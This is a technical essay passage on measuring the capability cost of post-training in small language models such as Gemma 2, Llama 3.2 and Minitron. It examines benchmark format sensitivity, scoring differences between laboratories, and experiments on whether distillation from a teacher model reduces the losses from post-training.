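A model can fail a question because it lacks the knowledge or because it doesn't answer in the expected form. Suppose that formatting problems take e_B points off the base model's score and e_A points off the post-trained model's. Then

published cost = true cost − (e_B − e_A).

If the base model loses 5 points to formatting (e_B) and the post-trained model loses 1 (e_A), a true cost of 3 points would be measured as −1.0, the figure for Gemma 2 9B. Post-training teaches a model to answer questions, so e_A is probably smaller than e_B, and the published cost is probably too low.

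*Gemma 2* conjectures that post-trained models understand formatted questions better, while base models are sensitive to formatting. It also reports how much each model's MMLU score varied across 12 combinations of prompt format and scoring method. The standard deviation was 2.1 points for the 2B model, 0.9 for the 9B and 1.0 for the 27B, compared with 6.9 for Mistral 7B. The paper doesn't indicate whether the Gemma models were base or post-trained. If the 12 scores follow a bell curve, the best should be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, or 3.4 points for the 2B model and 1.5 for the 9B. Giving a base model its best format could therefore erase most of the 2B model's gain from post-training and all of the 9B's. A fair test would also give the post-trained model its best format, but if that model is less sensitive to format, its score would rise less and the gap would still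 narrow.

Scores from different laboratories vary even more. With 25 examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scores 79.7 on ARC-Challenge in Meta's evaluation and 57.9 in the evaluation by Sreenivas and colleagues at NVIDIA. The difference is probably due to the scoring method. Muralidharan and colleagues list NVIDIA's metric as "acc_norm", which compares the probabilities of the full answers after adjusting for length, while Meta's label, "acc_char", suggests a comparison of answer letters. Subtracting NVIDIA's base score from Meta's post-trained score would give a gain of 25.5 points, compared with 3.7 when both scores come from Meta. On MBPP, the post-trained Gemma 2 2B scores 36.6 in Google DeepMind's few-shot evaluation and 50.4 in NVIDIA's, which gives no examples. Even on MMLU, Meta's and NVIDIA's scores for the base Llama 3.1 8B differ by 1.4 points, which is more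 than the size of the capability cost for five of the ten models in the first table. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) avoids direct comparison with outside models for a similar reason and refers readers to third-party leaderboards.

Even within one document, Meta's before-and-after scores don't meet the requirement that both come from the same test under the same conditions. The model card that NousResearch reposted labels the base MMLU scores "acc_char" and the post-trained ones "acc". Meta doesn't define either label there, but the change suggests two ways of reading an answer. For ARC-Challenge, the number of examples in the prompt also drops from 25 to zero.

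The largest gain in the table, 17.1 points for Llama 3.2 1B, is also the hardest to interpret, because the base model scored only 32.2 on a test where guessing gives 25. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. If a is its accuracy, the share it knows is

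(k × a − 1) / (k − 1).

For the 1B base model this is (4 × 0.322 − 1) / 3, or 9.6 percent. Post-training could therefore remove at most 9.6 points of knowledge that this test could detect. The same formula gives 32.4 percent for the post-trained model. Much of this gain probably came from the model learning to connect knowledge it already had to the letters A to D, since post-training seems unlikely to have taught a 1B model the answers to almost a quarter of MMLU. The exam-like questions in Meta's fine-tuning mix would have helped with that connection.

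Some scores can rise because a model has become worse. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, pruned the feed-forward layers of the Llama 3.2 base models without retraining them. Removing 60 percent of the feed-forward neurons left the 1B model close to useless and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 11.6 to 323. Yet its score on the multiple-answer version of TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods, rose from 37.7 to 46.6. Post-training the intact model raised the score only to 43.8. Martra treats the rise under pruning as an effect of the scoring, and a rise after post-training should be read with the same caution.

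The published post-training scores also omit the tests most likely to show a loss. The Gemma Team ran 17 tests on its base models and repeated two of them after post-training. Meta's card lists seven English tests for the base models and repeats two, and NVIDIA repeated four of nine. The Gemma Team published TriviaQA scores for its base models (60.4 for the 2B and 76.6 for the 9B) but not for the post-trained ones. This gap is significant because He and colleagues' undistilled 1B model lost points on TriviaQA while gaining many in mathematics.

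### Independent measurements

Independent researchers have partly filled the gap. Martra evaluated both versions of Llama 3.2 1B with the same release of a standard evaluation program and the same number of examples.

| Test | Base | Post-trained | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 31.1 | 45.6 | −14.5 |
| GSM8K | 6.6 | 33.9 | −27.3 |
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 10.4 | 36.4 | −26.0 |
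| TruthfulQA, multiple answers | 37.7 | 43.8 | −6.1 |

The MMLU gain is still 14.5 points, so the change in Meta's scoring labels can explain only a small part of the 17.1-point gain. However, scoring both models with the same program doesn't remove the difference in format sensitivity, and the base model still scores near chance. Martra also tested the 3B base model, which scored 56.1 on MMLU and 26.8 on GSM8K, but not its post-trained version.

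All four tests reward either picking an option or following a format. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) instead had models produce facts such as the area of a lake. They sampled 8 to 12 answers per question and counted a question as correct if the most common answer was within 5 percent of the true figure. To keep the prompt from favouring one version, they gave the post-trained models both a chat prompt and the unfinished sentences used with the base models.

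Post-training lowered Gemma 2 27B's score on 100 questions about area from 0.72 to 0.64, both in chat and on unfinished sentences. Mistral NeMo 12B, the parent of the 8B Minitron, fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in chat and 0.66 on unfinished sentences. A drop of 0.08 is only eight questions, and the researchers chose each model's best wording on the same questions they scored. They then ran a complete answering system on 475 test items covering six kinds of fact, changing only the model's weights. In that test, post-training lowered Mistral NeMo's score by 0.016 and did not lower Gemma 2 27B's.

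Khalil and Mourad's results for Gemma 3 were much worse. The 27B model fell from 0.88 to 0.59 on area questions, and the 12B from 0.72 to 0.37. Both lost 0.085 in the complete system. The share of area questions that the 27B answered correctly in at least one sample fell from 0.95 to 0.69. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the model forgot facts it had learned. That may be right, but post-training often makes a model's answers less varied, which lowers this measure even if every fact is still stored.

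*ListQA* (2026) found the opposite when models answered factual questions with lists. Post-training substantially improved the scores of all three models tested. The base models were given examples to imitate, but also a minimal chat template, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Part of the improvement came from more structured and relevant answers. Post-trained models also tended to list too few items, which suggests some caution that would lower a recall score.

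A model's MMLU score can stay stable while its recall drops sharply. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions with explanations. Its accuracy on the non-medical part of MMLU rose from 64.8 to 65.5, while its exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 65.0 to 44.0. When the researchers tested the same facts in both formats, open-ended accuracy fell from 63.1 to 43.8 and multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed, so the split wasn't caused by the benchmarks' different subject matter.

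Most of the facts were still in the model, however. Chen and colleagues examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning but not after, and in 77.3 percent of them the answer was too long or in the wrong format. After being shown four examples, the model answered 90 percent of the 300 correctly. Exact-match recall alone would therefore have overstated the loss of knowledge, although MMLU alone would not have revealed the problem. The size of the drop can't be applied to Llama 3.2 or Gemma 2, because training on medical questions is much narrower than turning a model into an assistant.

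Post-training can raise recall too. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 63.5 to 69.9 on TriviaQA and from 30.2 to 46.4 on Natural Questions, another test of factual recall. Its TriviaQA score was 62.4 after supervised fine-tuning and 64.4 after DPO. Llama 3.1 8B had no pretraining teacher, so a gain in open-ended recall after post-training would not by itself show that earlier distillation had protected a model.

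*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) tests models without an answer format. It cuts off sentences from specialist papers just before a technical term and records where the correct next token ranks among all the tokens the model might produce. Unlike a probability, this rank doesn't change when post-training makes a model uniformly more or less confident. Across six pairs of base and chat models, the base versions generally did better. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B lost the most, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 1.5B lost less and occasionally improved. The test probably favours base models, since pretraining teaches models to continue documents, so it errs in the opposite direction from MMLU.

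These measurements suggest that the scores in the published tables did rise, but that a good deal of the gain comes from better test-taking. They leave a large gap in the evidence because none of them measures open-ended recall in Gemma 2 2B or 9B, Llama 3.2 or a Minitron model before and after post-training.

### Comparing each small model with a larger sibling

Each family has a larger related model that was pretrained without a teacher, so each allows one comparison that might help separate the two stages. In the table, a positive difference means the model with a pretraining teacher lost less capability.

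| Without a pretraining teacher | With one | Test | Cost without | Cost with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | MBPP | −4.8 | −6.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | −2.7 | −5.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B, width | MMLU | −2.7 | 0.6 | −3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B, depth | MMLU | −2.7 | −2.5 | −0.2 |
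| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B, width | GSM8K | −35.2 | −38.6 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B, depth | GSM8K | −35.2 | −54.3 | 19.1 |

The differences on MMLU don't agree in sign. The Gemma pair is the cleanest comparison because one team trained both models and apparently gave them the same post-training, and it shows no difference on MMLU. The 2.0-point difference on MBPP is too small to interpret. MBPP's test set has 500 problems. Assuming the two models' gains are independent, sampling error alone would put the 95 percent interval at about 3 points either way, even if neither model lost any problem it had solved before.

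In the notation K(p, a), the 9B model gives K(1, 1) and the 27B gives K(0, 1). Adding the model's size as a subscript shows what the comparison contains:

K₂₇(0, 1) − K₉(1, 1) = [ K₂₇(0, 1) − K₉(0, 1) ] + [ K₉(0, 1) − K₉(1, 1) ].

The first bracket is the effect of the 27B's greater size and longer training, and the second is the effect of a pretraining teacher on a 9B model. The published scores give only their sum, which is zero on MMLU, so both effects could be zero or they could cancel. For example, if a 9B model without a pretraining teacher would have had a capability cost 2 points higher than the 27B's, the teacher reduced the 9B's cost by 2 points.

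Model size could shift the first bracket in either direction, since Harmon and colleagues found that larger models tend to forget less in instruction tuning but also gain less. Differences within families can be large. Gemma 2 2B and 9B both had pretraining teachers, and their MMLU costs differ by 2.9 points. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B also both had teachers, and theirs differ by 11.7 points. These differences are as large as the ones meant to show a teacher's effect.

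The two Minitron 4B models pruned from Llama 3.1 8B show the same effect with size held constant. They differ only in pruning method, yet their capability costs differ by 3.1 points on MMLU and 15.7 on GSM8K. The depth-pruned base model scored 24.4 points lower than the other on GSM8K, and post-training narrowed that gap to 8.7, so a very negative cost can simply mean that the base model started low.

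Another weakness of the Minitron comparison is that Meta post-trained the 8B parent, while NVIDIA post-trained the 4B models. NVIDIA's Minitron papers don't include the scores needed to make the same comparison for the other Minitron models. Muralidharan and colleagues give base MMLU scores of 66.6 for Nemotron-4 15B and 63.8 for the 8B model they cut from it, but no post-trained score for either. Sreenivas and colleagues give only base scores for Mistral NeMo 12B.

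Comparing Gemma 2 27B with Gemma 3 27B holds size roughly constant. Only Gemma 3 27B had a pretraining teacher, and its capability cost in Khalil and Mourad's complete system was 0.085, compared with 0.000 for Gemma 2 27B. This is weak evidence against the idea that pretraining distillation protects a model's knowledge during post-training, because Google DeepMind also changed the data and the post-training, and added vision.

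None of these comparisons can measure the effect of alignment distillation. Every model in the table had, or probably had, help from larger models in post-training, so a is always 1. K(1, 0) requires a score for the same small base model after comparable post-training without a larger model, and no developer of these families has published one. Even a sibling comparison with perfectly matched sizes and token counts would measure only what the pretraining teacher contributed.

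### A sound way to measure the cost

Better measurement can at least establish whether there is a capability loss to explain, and most of it requires only the released weights. The base and post-trained versions of a model should run in the same program, on the same questions, with the same scoring rule. Harmon and colleagues gave base models a few examples only to show the answer format, and stopped generation after the first answer because base models sometimes generate more questions. The post-trained model should be tested with the same examples, once in its chat template and once as plain text. Neither format is always better. On Khalil and Mourad's area questions, plain text improved Mistral NeMo's score by 0.03 and worsened Gemma 3 12B's by 0.05.

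The evaluator should then test each version in perhaps a dozen formats, including different orders of the options, since *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* found that reordering MMLU's options changes which models rank highest. Averaging over the formats gives an estimate of the capability loss that doesn't depend on one favorable prompt. A second figure, with each version in its best format, comes closer to comparing what the two can do. The evaluator should choose the best format on one set of questions and score it on another, because using the same questions for both would inflate the result.

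The tests should include both open-ended recall and multiple choice, preferably on the same facts, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Recall needs two scores, one for exact matches and one that accepts a correct answer in any wording. If only the exact-match score falls, the model's wording has changed. If both fall, retesting with a few examples in the prompt can show whether the facts are still accessible.

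Evaluators should also record results question by question. A gain of 1 point might mean that the model lost 1 percent of the questions and gained 2 percent, or that it lost 8 and gained 9. Some of these changes are luck. Under Harmon and colleagues' assumptions, the expected share of questions that flip from right to wrong through guessing is

(1 − a_before) × (1 − a_after) / (k − 1),

and the same share flips the other way. With Meta's scores for Llama 3.2 1B this is 11.5 percent of MMLU, while for Gemma 2 9B it is 2.7 percent. Subtracting it from the observed losses leaves an estimate of real ones. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness, which causes flips that this correction doesn't cover, so always taking the most probable token would be cleaner.

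The same records provide an interval for the cost. If L is the share of questions lost, G the share gained and N the number of questions, the standard error of the change is

√( [ G + L − (G − L)² ] / N ).

MMLU has about 14,000 questions. For a gain of 1 point, the 95 percent interval is about 0.7 to 1.3 points if the model went from right to wrong on 1 percent of questions and from wrong to right on 2 percent. It is about 0.3 to 1.7 points if those shares were 8 and 9 percent. Format is a bigger reason than sampling error to doubt Gemma 2 9B's gain on MMLU, so the interval should appear alongside the spread in scores across formats. MBPP has only 500 problems, so its intervals are more than five times as wide for the same percentages of changed answers.

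The last requirement is one that only developers can meet for these models, which is to report scores after each stage of post-training. If S is the score after supervised fine-tuning, the cost splits into two parts:

B − A = (B − S) + (S − A).

The published Gemma, Llama and Minitron scores cover only the models before and after post-training, so they don't separate the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Gemma 2 uses the larger model's answers and token probabilities in fine-tuning, and the large reward model in reinforcement learning. If fine-tuning lost 4 points and reinforcement learning gained 5, the measured cost would be −1, the same as if fine-tuning changed nothing and reinforcement learning added 1.

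## Same post-training, differently trained base models

Comparing models within a published family doesn't isolate the effect of a pretraining teacher, because the models also differ in size, data and recipe. A better test is to pretrain the same student with and without a teacher, then give every version the same post-training. He et al. did this with OLMo-2 1B, whose data, recipes and intermediate checkpoints are public.

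The student had already trained on 4 trillion tokens with no teacher. He et al. gave it another 60 billion tokens of mid-training on filtered web pages, instruction data, mathematics, scientific papers, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. One version trained with ordinary next-token prediction. The others split the loss equally between the ordinary target and a teacher's probabilities (α = 0.5), with OLMo-2 7B Instruct or 13B Instruct as the teacher and either forward or reverse KL. Every version then went through OLMo-2's post-training, with no further distillation: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and two rounds of reinforcement learning with rewards for answers a program can check, such as the result of a calculation.

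The table gives scores before and after post-training. OpenBookQA is a multiple-choice science test, and DROP is a reading comprehension test whose questions often require counting or arithmetic.

| Teacher in mid-training | MMLU | OpenBookQA | DROP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 → 32.3 | 51.8 → 52.4 | 29.8 → 32.7 | 40.4 → 67.0 |
| 7B, forward KL | 49.5 → 42.2 | 61.8 → 57.4 | 41.9 → 38.4 | 57.8 → 76.2 |
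| 7B, reverse KL | 50.1 → 46.2 | 62.8 → 53.0 | 43.1 → 40.5 | 62.1 → 73.8 |
| 13B, forward KL | 47.5 → 36.1 | 56.2 → 56.4 | 33.1 → 35.7 | 52.7 → 72.1 |
| 13B, reverse KL | 48.4 → 38.2 | 60.0 → 55.2 | 37.3 → 38.7 | 59.2 → 75.1 |

Post-training lowered MMLU by 11.3 points when the base model was trained without a teacher, by 7.3 when it was distilled from the 7B teacher with forward KL, and by 3.9 with reverse KL. Distillation before post-training therefore reduced the drop by 4.0 or 7.4 points. Even the smaller reduction exceeds the published change in MMLU for eight of the ten Gemma, Llama and Minitron models and their relatives. An effect of this size could easily account for a small published drop.

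Whether distillation reduces the decline depends on the teacher, though. With the 13B teacher and forward KL, the decline was 11.4 points, slightly more than with no teacher. On other tests, even the 7B teacher's students fared worse than the undistilled model. On OpenBookQA, the undistilled model gained 0.6 points, while the students lost 4.4 and 9.8. On DROP, it gained 2.9 points, while they lost 3.5 and 2.6.

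OpenBookQA has only 500 test questions, so some of this could be luck. If post-training changes whether a fifth of each model's answers are correct, sampling error could make the two models' score drops differ by up to about 5.5 points in either direction. The 5.0-point difference for forward KL is just inside that range, and the 10.4-point difference for reverse KL is well outside it. MMLU has enough questions that sampling error can't explain the smaller drops there. But the scores appear to come from one training run per condition, and He and colleagues' significance tests don't measure how much a second run would differ.

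### A smaller loss and a higher final score

In the notation used earlier, the saving from a pretraining teacher at a fixed a is

K(0, a) − K(1, a) = [ A(1, a) − A(0, a) ] − [ B(1) − B(0) ].

The first bracket is the distilled model's lead after post-training and the second is its lead before, so the saving is positive only if the lead grows. On MMLU, the student of the 7B teacher with forward KL led by 5.9 points before post-training and 9.9 after, which gives the saving of 4.0. On OpenBookQA, its lead shrank from 10.0 to 5.0. By definition, distillation therefore raised the capability cost of post-training on OpenBookQA by 5 points, even though the distilled model still scored 5 points higher afterward.

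This happens across groups of tests. The next table gives He and colleagues' average scores on six reasoning tests, three factual recall tests, and six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, including MMLU.

| Teacher in mid-training | Reasoning: cost | Reasoning: final | Recall: cost | Recall: final | Multiple choice: cost | Multiple choice: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.3 | 38.5 | 2.8 | 27.5 | 1.7 | 39.6 |
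| 7B, forward KL | −9.6 | 45.7 | 1.6 | 27.4 | 2.4 | 44.6 |
| 7B, reverse KL | −5.6 | 44.4 | 1.3 | 27.2 | 3.3 | 44.4 |
| 13B, forward KL | −10.5 | 42.4 | 0.6 | 28.4 | 1.7 | 42.1 |
| 13B, reverse KL | −8.1 | 45.1 | 0.7 | 28.0 | 3.1 | 42.4 |

On reasoning, the undistilled model gained the most in post-training because it started so far behind, but it still had the worst final score. On multiple choice, three of the four distilled models lost more in post-training than the undistilled one, and the fourth lost about as much, but all four finished at least 2.5 points ahead of it. MMLU is unusual among the multiple-choice tests. On the other five, the undistilled model gained 0.2 points on average, while the students of the 7B teacher lost 1.4 with forward KL and 3.1 with reverse KL.

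So "distillation protects a model during post-training" and "distillation gives a better model after post-training" are separate claims, and this experiment supports the second much more consistently. The final score matters for choosing a model, but explaining why Gemma 2 loses so little requires knowing how much the score drops during post-training.

Factual recall is the only group of tests on which every distilled model lost less in post-training than the model trained without a teacher. However, the 7B teacher's advantage mostly disappears when the losses are compared with what mid-training had added. The student averaged 27.2 on the three recall tests before mid-training, and post-training erased about nine-tenths of the gain since then, both without a teacher and with the 7B teacher and forward KL. With the 13B teacher and forward KL, the student kept about two-thirds of its gain,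 so it looks better protected.

The same adjustment makes the distilled models look better on MMLU. The student scored 26.9 before mid-training, barely above the 25 expected from guessing, so nearly all of the margin it could lose came from mid-training. Post-training removed 61 percent of the undistilled model's margin over guessing, compared with 30 percent for the model distilled from the 7B teacher and 51 percent for the one distilled from the 13B teacher, both with forward KL. The model distilled from the 13B teacher lost a smaller share of its margin than the undistilled model, although it lost no fewer points.

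### Where in post-training the losses occur

He and colleagues also report scores after each stage. On MMLU they were as follows.

| Teacher in mid-training | Before | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After first RL round | After second RL round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 39.2 | 41.1 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| 7B, forward KL | 49.5 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 42.2 |
| 7B, reverse KL | 50.1 | 48.9 | 48.8 | 45.3 | 46.2 |
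| 13B, forward KL | 47.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 |
| 13B, reverse KL | 48.4 | 47.3 | 47.8 | 36.2 | 38.2 |

The undistilled model lost 2.5 points over fine-tuning and DPO combined, while the four distilled models lost between 0.3 and 1.6. In the first round of reinforcement learning, the undistilled model lost another 10.0 points and the two students of the 13B teacher lost 10.9 and 11.6, which erased most or all of the students' earlier advantage.

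The scores after DPO are probably a better guide to Llama 3.2 and Minitron than the final scores, because their developers describe fine-tuning and preference training but no later reinforcement learning on answers checked by a program. If so, a pretraining teacher might raise their MMLU scores by a point or two instead of four to seven.

The drop in the first reinforcement-learning round is also odd. The undistilled model lost 10.0 points on MMLU while gaining 16.7 on GSM8K, 2.0 on ARC-Challenge and 3.6 on OpenBookQA. If it had forgotten much school science, its ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA scores should have fallen too. Perhaps the model learned a way of answering that suits calculations but not MMLU's format. He and colleagues don't diagnose the drop. Retesting these checkpoints in a dozen formats would show how much of the 7B teacher's protection against the drop comes from retaining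 knowledge and how much from avoiding this way of answering.

Factual recall followed a different pattern, with the undistilled model losing 1.6 of its 2.8 points in supervised fine-tuning. He and colleagues had found that models forgot the most facts at this stage, so they had already lowered its learning rate, which slightly reduced reasoning performance. The standard learning rate would presumably have caused larger recall losses and might have changed the result of the comparison between the models.

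### How far the result carries over

The distilled models in this experiment differ in important ways from Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Minitron. He and colleagues used instruction-tuned teachers, which they state worked better than the base versions. They did not run the full comparison with base-model teachers, so the benefit on MMLU could come from behavior the teachers learned in instruction tuning rather than from distillation in general. That possibility is the biggest obstacle to applying the result to the second-generation Minitron models, whose teachers were base models.

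Distillation also started at different times, since Gemma 2 2B and 9B had a teacher throughout pretraining and this student had one only after 4 trillion tokens. He and colleagues did train 1B students from random weights on 100 billion tokens, and a moderate amount of forward KL improved both reasoning and factual recall. In mid-training, it improved reasoning but held back recall. They post-trained only the mid-trained models, so the experiment closest to Gemma 2 does not cover post-training, and neither do Gemma 2's own ablations. Gemma 2 and Minitron also used only the teacher's targets, while those targets had half the weight in these students' loss.

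The shared post-training data may contain answers written by larger models. That wouldn't bias the comparison, because every student trained on the same data, but the experiment would then measure K(0, 1) − K(1, 1) instead of K(0, 0) − K(1, 0), the bracket needed in the original decomposition. The two could differ if, for example, a student that has already learned from an instruction-tuned teacher assigns higher probability to another large model's answers.

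### A lead that faded

A second mid-training experiment seems to contradict the first. In *ReMiT*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) use a model that has finished reinforcement learning to guide the mid-training of the next base model. They keep the ordinary one-hot target but give each token a weight between 0.8 and 1.2, with more weight where the finished model is more confident than the student. As a baseline, they distill from the same finished model with forward KL. The table shows that baseline's scores on OLMo-1B, averaged over ten tests.

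| Stage | No teacher | Distilled | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| After mid-training | 22.35 | 29.78 | 7.43 |
| After fine-tuning | 27.45 | 30.56 | 3.11 |
| After DPO | 29.43 | 29.37 | −0.06 |
| After reinforcement learning | 29.57 | 31.00 | 1.43 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that distillation's early advantage fades. The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because they tested the mid-trained models with examples in the prompt and the post-trained ones mostly without, on a somewhat different set of ten tests. We therefore can't use these averages to measure how much capability post-training removed. The decline from fine-tuning to DPO is real, however, because they scored both stages on the same tests.

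Before fine-tuning, the distilled model led the undistilled one by an average of 7.4 points across ten scores. IFEval, which tests instruction following, contributed 2.9 of those points, with the distilled model scoring 45.6 and the undistilled one 16.2. Fine-tuning then taught the undistilled model to follow instructions nearly as well, and the IFEval scores became 58.0 and 56.8. The distilled model's remaining average lead comes entirely from two programming tests and their stricter versions, which make up four of the ten scores. On the other six tests, it was slightly behind on average.

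The amounts of text, 50 billion and 60 billion tokens, are too close to explain why the two experiments disagree. The students also appear to be the same model, because both scored about 3 on GSM8K before mid-training. Other parts of the set-up differ considerably.

| | He and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Instruct models of 7B and 13B | The student's own size, after reinforcement learning |
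| Teacher's share of the loss | Half | Apparently all |
| Mid-training tokens | 60 billion | 50 billion |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0000745 | 0.0003 |
| Tests before and after post-training | The same | Partly different, with different prompts |

The teacher is probably the main reason. Huang and colleagues distilled from the publicly released, RL-tuned version of the same model, which is what this base model becomes after ordinary mid-training and post-training. Such a teacher can give the student the benefits of post-training early but adds little else, because the student would become something similar without distillation. A 7B teacher can pass on abilities that a 1B model wouldn't reach by itself. The GSM8K scores fit this account. The undistilled models finished almost level in the two experiments, at 67.0 and 66.7. The student of the 7B teacher (with forward KL) reached 76.2, while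 the student of the same-size teacher finished at 62.8, below the undistilled model.

The loss may have made this worse. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a 1.7B student on 50 billion tokens with 24 different teachers and several values of α. With a teacher of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, the student's accuracy on 15 tests rose by 1.5 percent when distillation made up a fifth of the loss, but fell by 0.9 percent when it made up all of the loss. Lu and Liu's teachers had no post-training, so the result applies only loosely to the teacher Huang and colleagues used, but it suggests that distillation could have done better than Huang and colleagues' baseline.

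Distillation kept most of its advantage on Youtu-LLM-2B, where Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison, again with a teacher the same size as the student. Its lead was 1.87 points after mid-training, 1.60 after fine-tuning and 1.53 after DPO, the last stage they report for this model. The lead was smaller than on OLMo-1B.

The two experiments also agree more than their summaries suggest, since leads on reasoning shrank during post-training in both. In He and colleagues' study, the average lead fell from 10.0 to 7.3 points with the 7B teacher and forward KL, and from 12.6 to 5.9 with reverse KL. Their students had a stronger teacher than those in the other study and kept more of their lead.

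### Soft targets as regularisation

One possible reason for a smaller loss is that a teacher's probabilities act as regularisation, meaning anything in training that discourages extreme solutions. Ordinary training keeps raising the probability of the token that came next until it reaches 1, which no finite logits can achieve. A teacher gives the student somewhere to stop. If the teacher assigns the correct token a probability of p_T and has a share α of the loss, the pushes from the two targets cancel when the student's own probability is

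p_S = (1 − α) + α p_T

at a softmax temperature of 1. With α = 0.5 and p_T = 0.6, the student stops at 0.8. Against a single alternative, this takes a difference of 1.4 between the two logits. Ordinary training would go on to 0.99, which takes a difference of 4.6, and would still not stop there. A model with less extreme logits might be easier to adjust in post-training without breaking something else. (He and colleagues used a temperature of 2, which changes the exact stopping point.)

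If softness helps by itself, the teacher shouldn't need to be stronger than the student. Lu and Liu found this for base models. A teacher identical to the student except for its random seed improved perplexity on unfamiliar kinds of text by 3.5 percent, and a 0.7B teacher trained on fewer tokens than the student raised accuracy on the 15 tests by 1.3 percent. Gains were generally larger on unfamiliar text than on text like the training data, as expected from regularisation. Stronger teachers weren't always better. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the 1.7B improved accuracy by 4.3 percent and the 8B by only 2.8 percent.

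None of that involves post-training, so it explains a better base model but doesn't settle how much the model loses in post-training. The results from He and colleagues are mixed. All four distilled students dropped less on MMLU than the undistilled model during fine-tuning and DPO, which fits the idea that soft targets reduce the drop. But in the first round of reinforcement learning, the students of the 13B teacher dropped slightly more than the undistilled model, although their targets were soft too. Training a student on artificially softened targets, with no teacher, would test the idea directly, but neither group reports post-training such a student.

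Soft targets also have a drawback that helps explain the recall scores. When the teacher is uncertain about a fact, its probabilities weaken the training signal toward the right answer and can even reverse it. He et al. sorted factual questions by the teacher's uncertainty and found that, after ordinary pretraining, the student had learned 67 percent of the facts in the most certain fifth and 5 percent of those in the least certain fifth. The facts left to learn in mid-training were therefore mostly those the teacher was least certain about. The distilled students learned fewer of these facts, so post-training had fewer to remove.

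This suggests using a teacher selectively. He and colleagues also tried distilling with reverse KL on only the fifth of tokens where the teacher was most certain, and using the ordinary target elsewhere. With the 13B teacher, this reduced the drop in MMLU score from 11.4 points (forward KL on every token) to 5.4. With the 7B teacher, the drop was 3.5 points, and the final MMLU score of 48.1 was the highest of any version. The 13B teacher's initial failure to reduce the drop thus had as much to do with how they used it as with its size.

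### A base model that is already halfway to an assistant

Both groups used post-trained teachers, so their distilled base models may have started post-training closer to its end result. If so, post-training should change them less, producing smaller gains on what it trains for and smaller losses elsewhere.

In He and colleagues' experiment, the student trained with the 7B teacher and forward KL gained 18.4 points on GSM8K instead of 26.6, and lost 7.3 on MMLU instead of 11.3. With reverse KL, the gain was only 11.7 and the loss 3.9. During fine-tuning, when an undistilled model first trains on large numbers of assistant-style answers, the undistilled student lost 4.4 points on MMLU, while the 7B teacher's forward-KL student lost only 0.4. Huang and colleagues offer more direct evidence that a distilled base model can already resemble an assistant. Their model had a very low KL divergence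 from its RL-tuned teacher, as well as the high score on IFEval.

A smaller change during post-training can't explain the results on OpenBookQA and DROP, where the students of the 7B teacher fell and the undistilled model rose. The students may have lost some of what they had just learned from the teacher, since their leads on both tests were large and recent. A direct test of the explanation would measure how far each model's probabilities move between the start and end of post-training on a fixed set of prompts. If the distilled models move less, and the saving disappears after adjusting for that, the smaller change explains the saving.

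The explanation should be weak for Minitron, whose pretraining teachers were base models. Whether it applies to Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 depends on details of their teachers that the developers don't disclose.

### Lost adaptability

Huang and colleagues instead attribute the fading lead to what they call over-alignment. They argue that distillation leaves the student so close to one teacher that it has less room to learn. On OLMo-1B, the undistilled model overtook the distilled one on GSM8K, by 8.0 points after DPO and 4.0 after reinforcement learning. On Youtu-LLM-2B, the distilled model was still 7.7 points ahead after DPO.

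The students trained by He and colleagues show little sign that distillation made them harder to post-train. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the undistilled model scored 62.1 after post-training, and the four distilled ones scored between 61.6 and 64.9. On MATH, the two rounds of reinforcement learning added 6.0 points to the undistilled model and 10.2 to the student distilled from the 7B teacher with forward KL. These results also resolve, at least for instruction following, the concern that a distilled model keeps its capabilities only because alignment has hardly changed it. IFEval doesn't cover the rarer behaviours that Cha and Cho were concerned about.

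There is better evidence that the length of pretraining affects how well a model can be fine-tuned. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B on the same instruction data. The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3 percent on an instruction-following test and about 2 percent on standard benchmarks. They did not see the effect in 7B models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

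To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more damage the same noise did. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Their theoretical model, a simple linear network, suggests a reason. Training learns the strongest patterns in the data first and weaker ones later, and each new pattern gives the noise another thing to damage. If a pattern has strength σ, the network has d dimensions and the noise has variance γ², then learning the pattern changes the loss after noise by at least

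2dγ²σ − σ².

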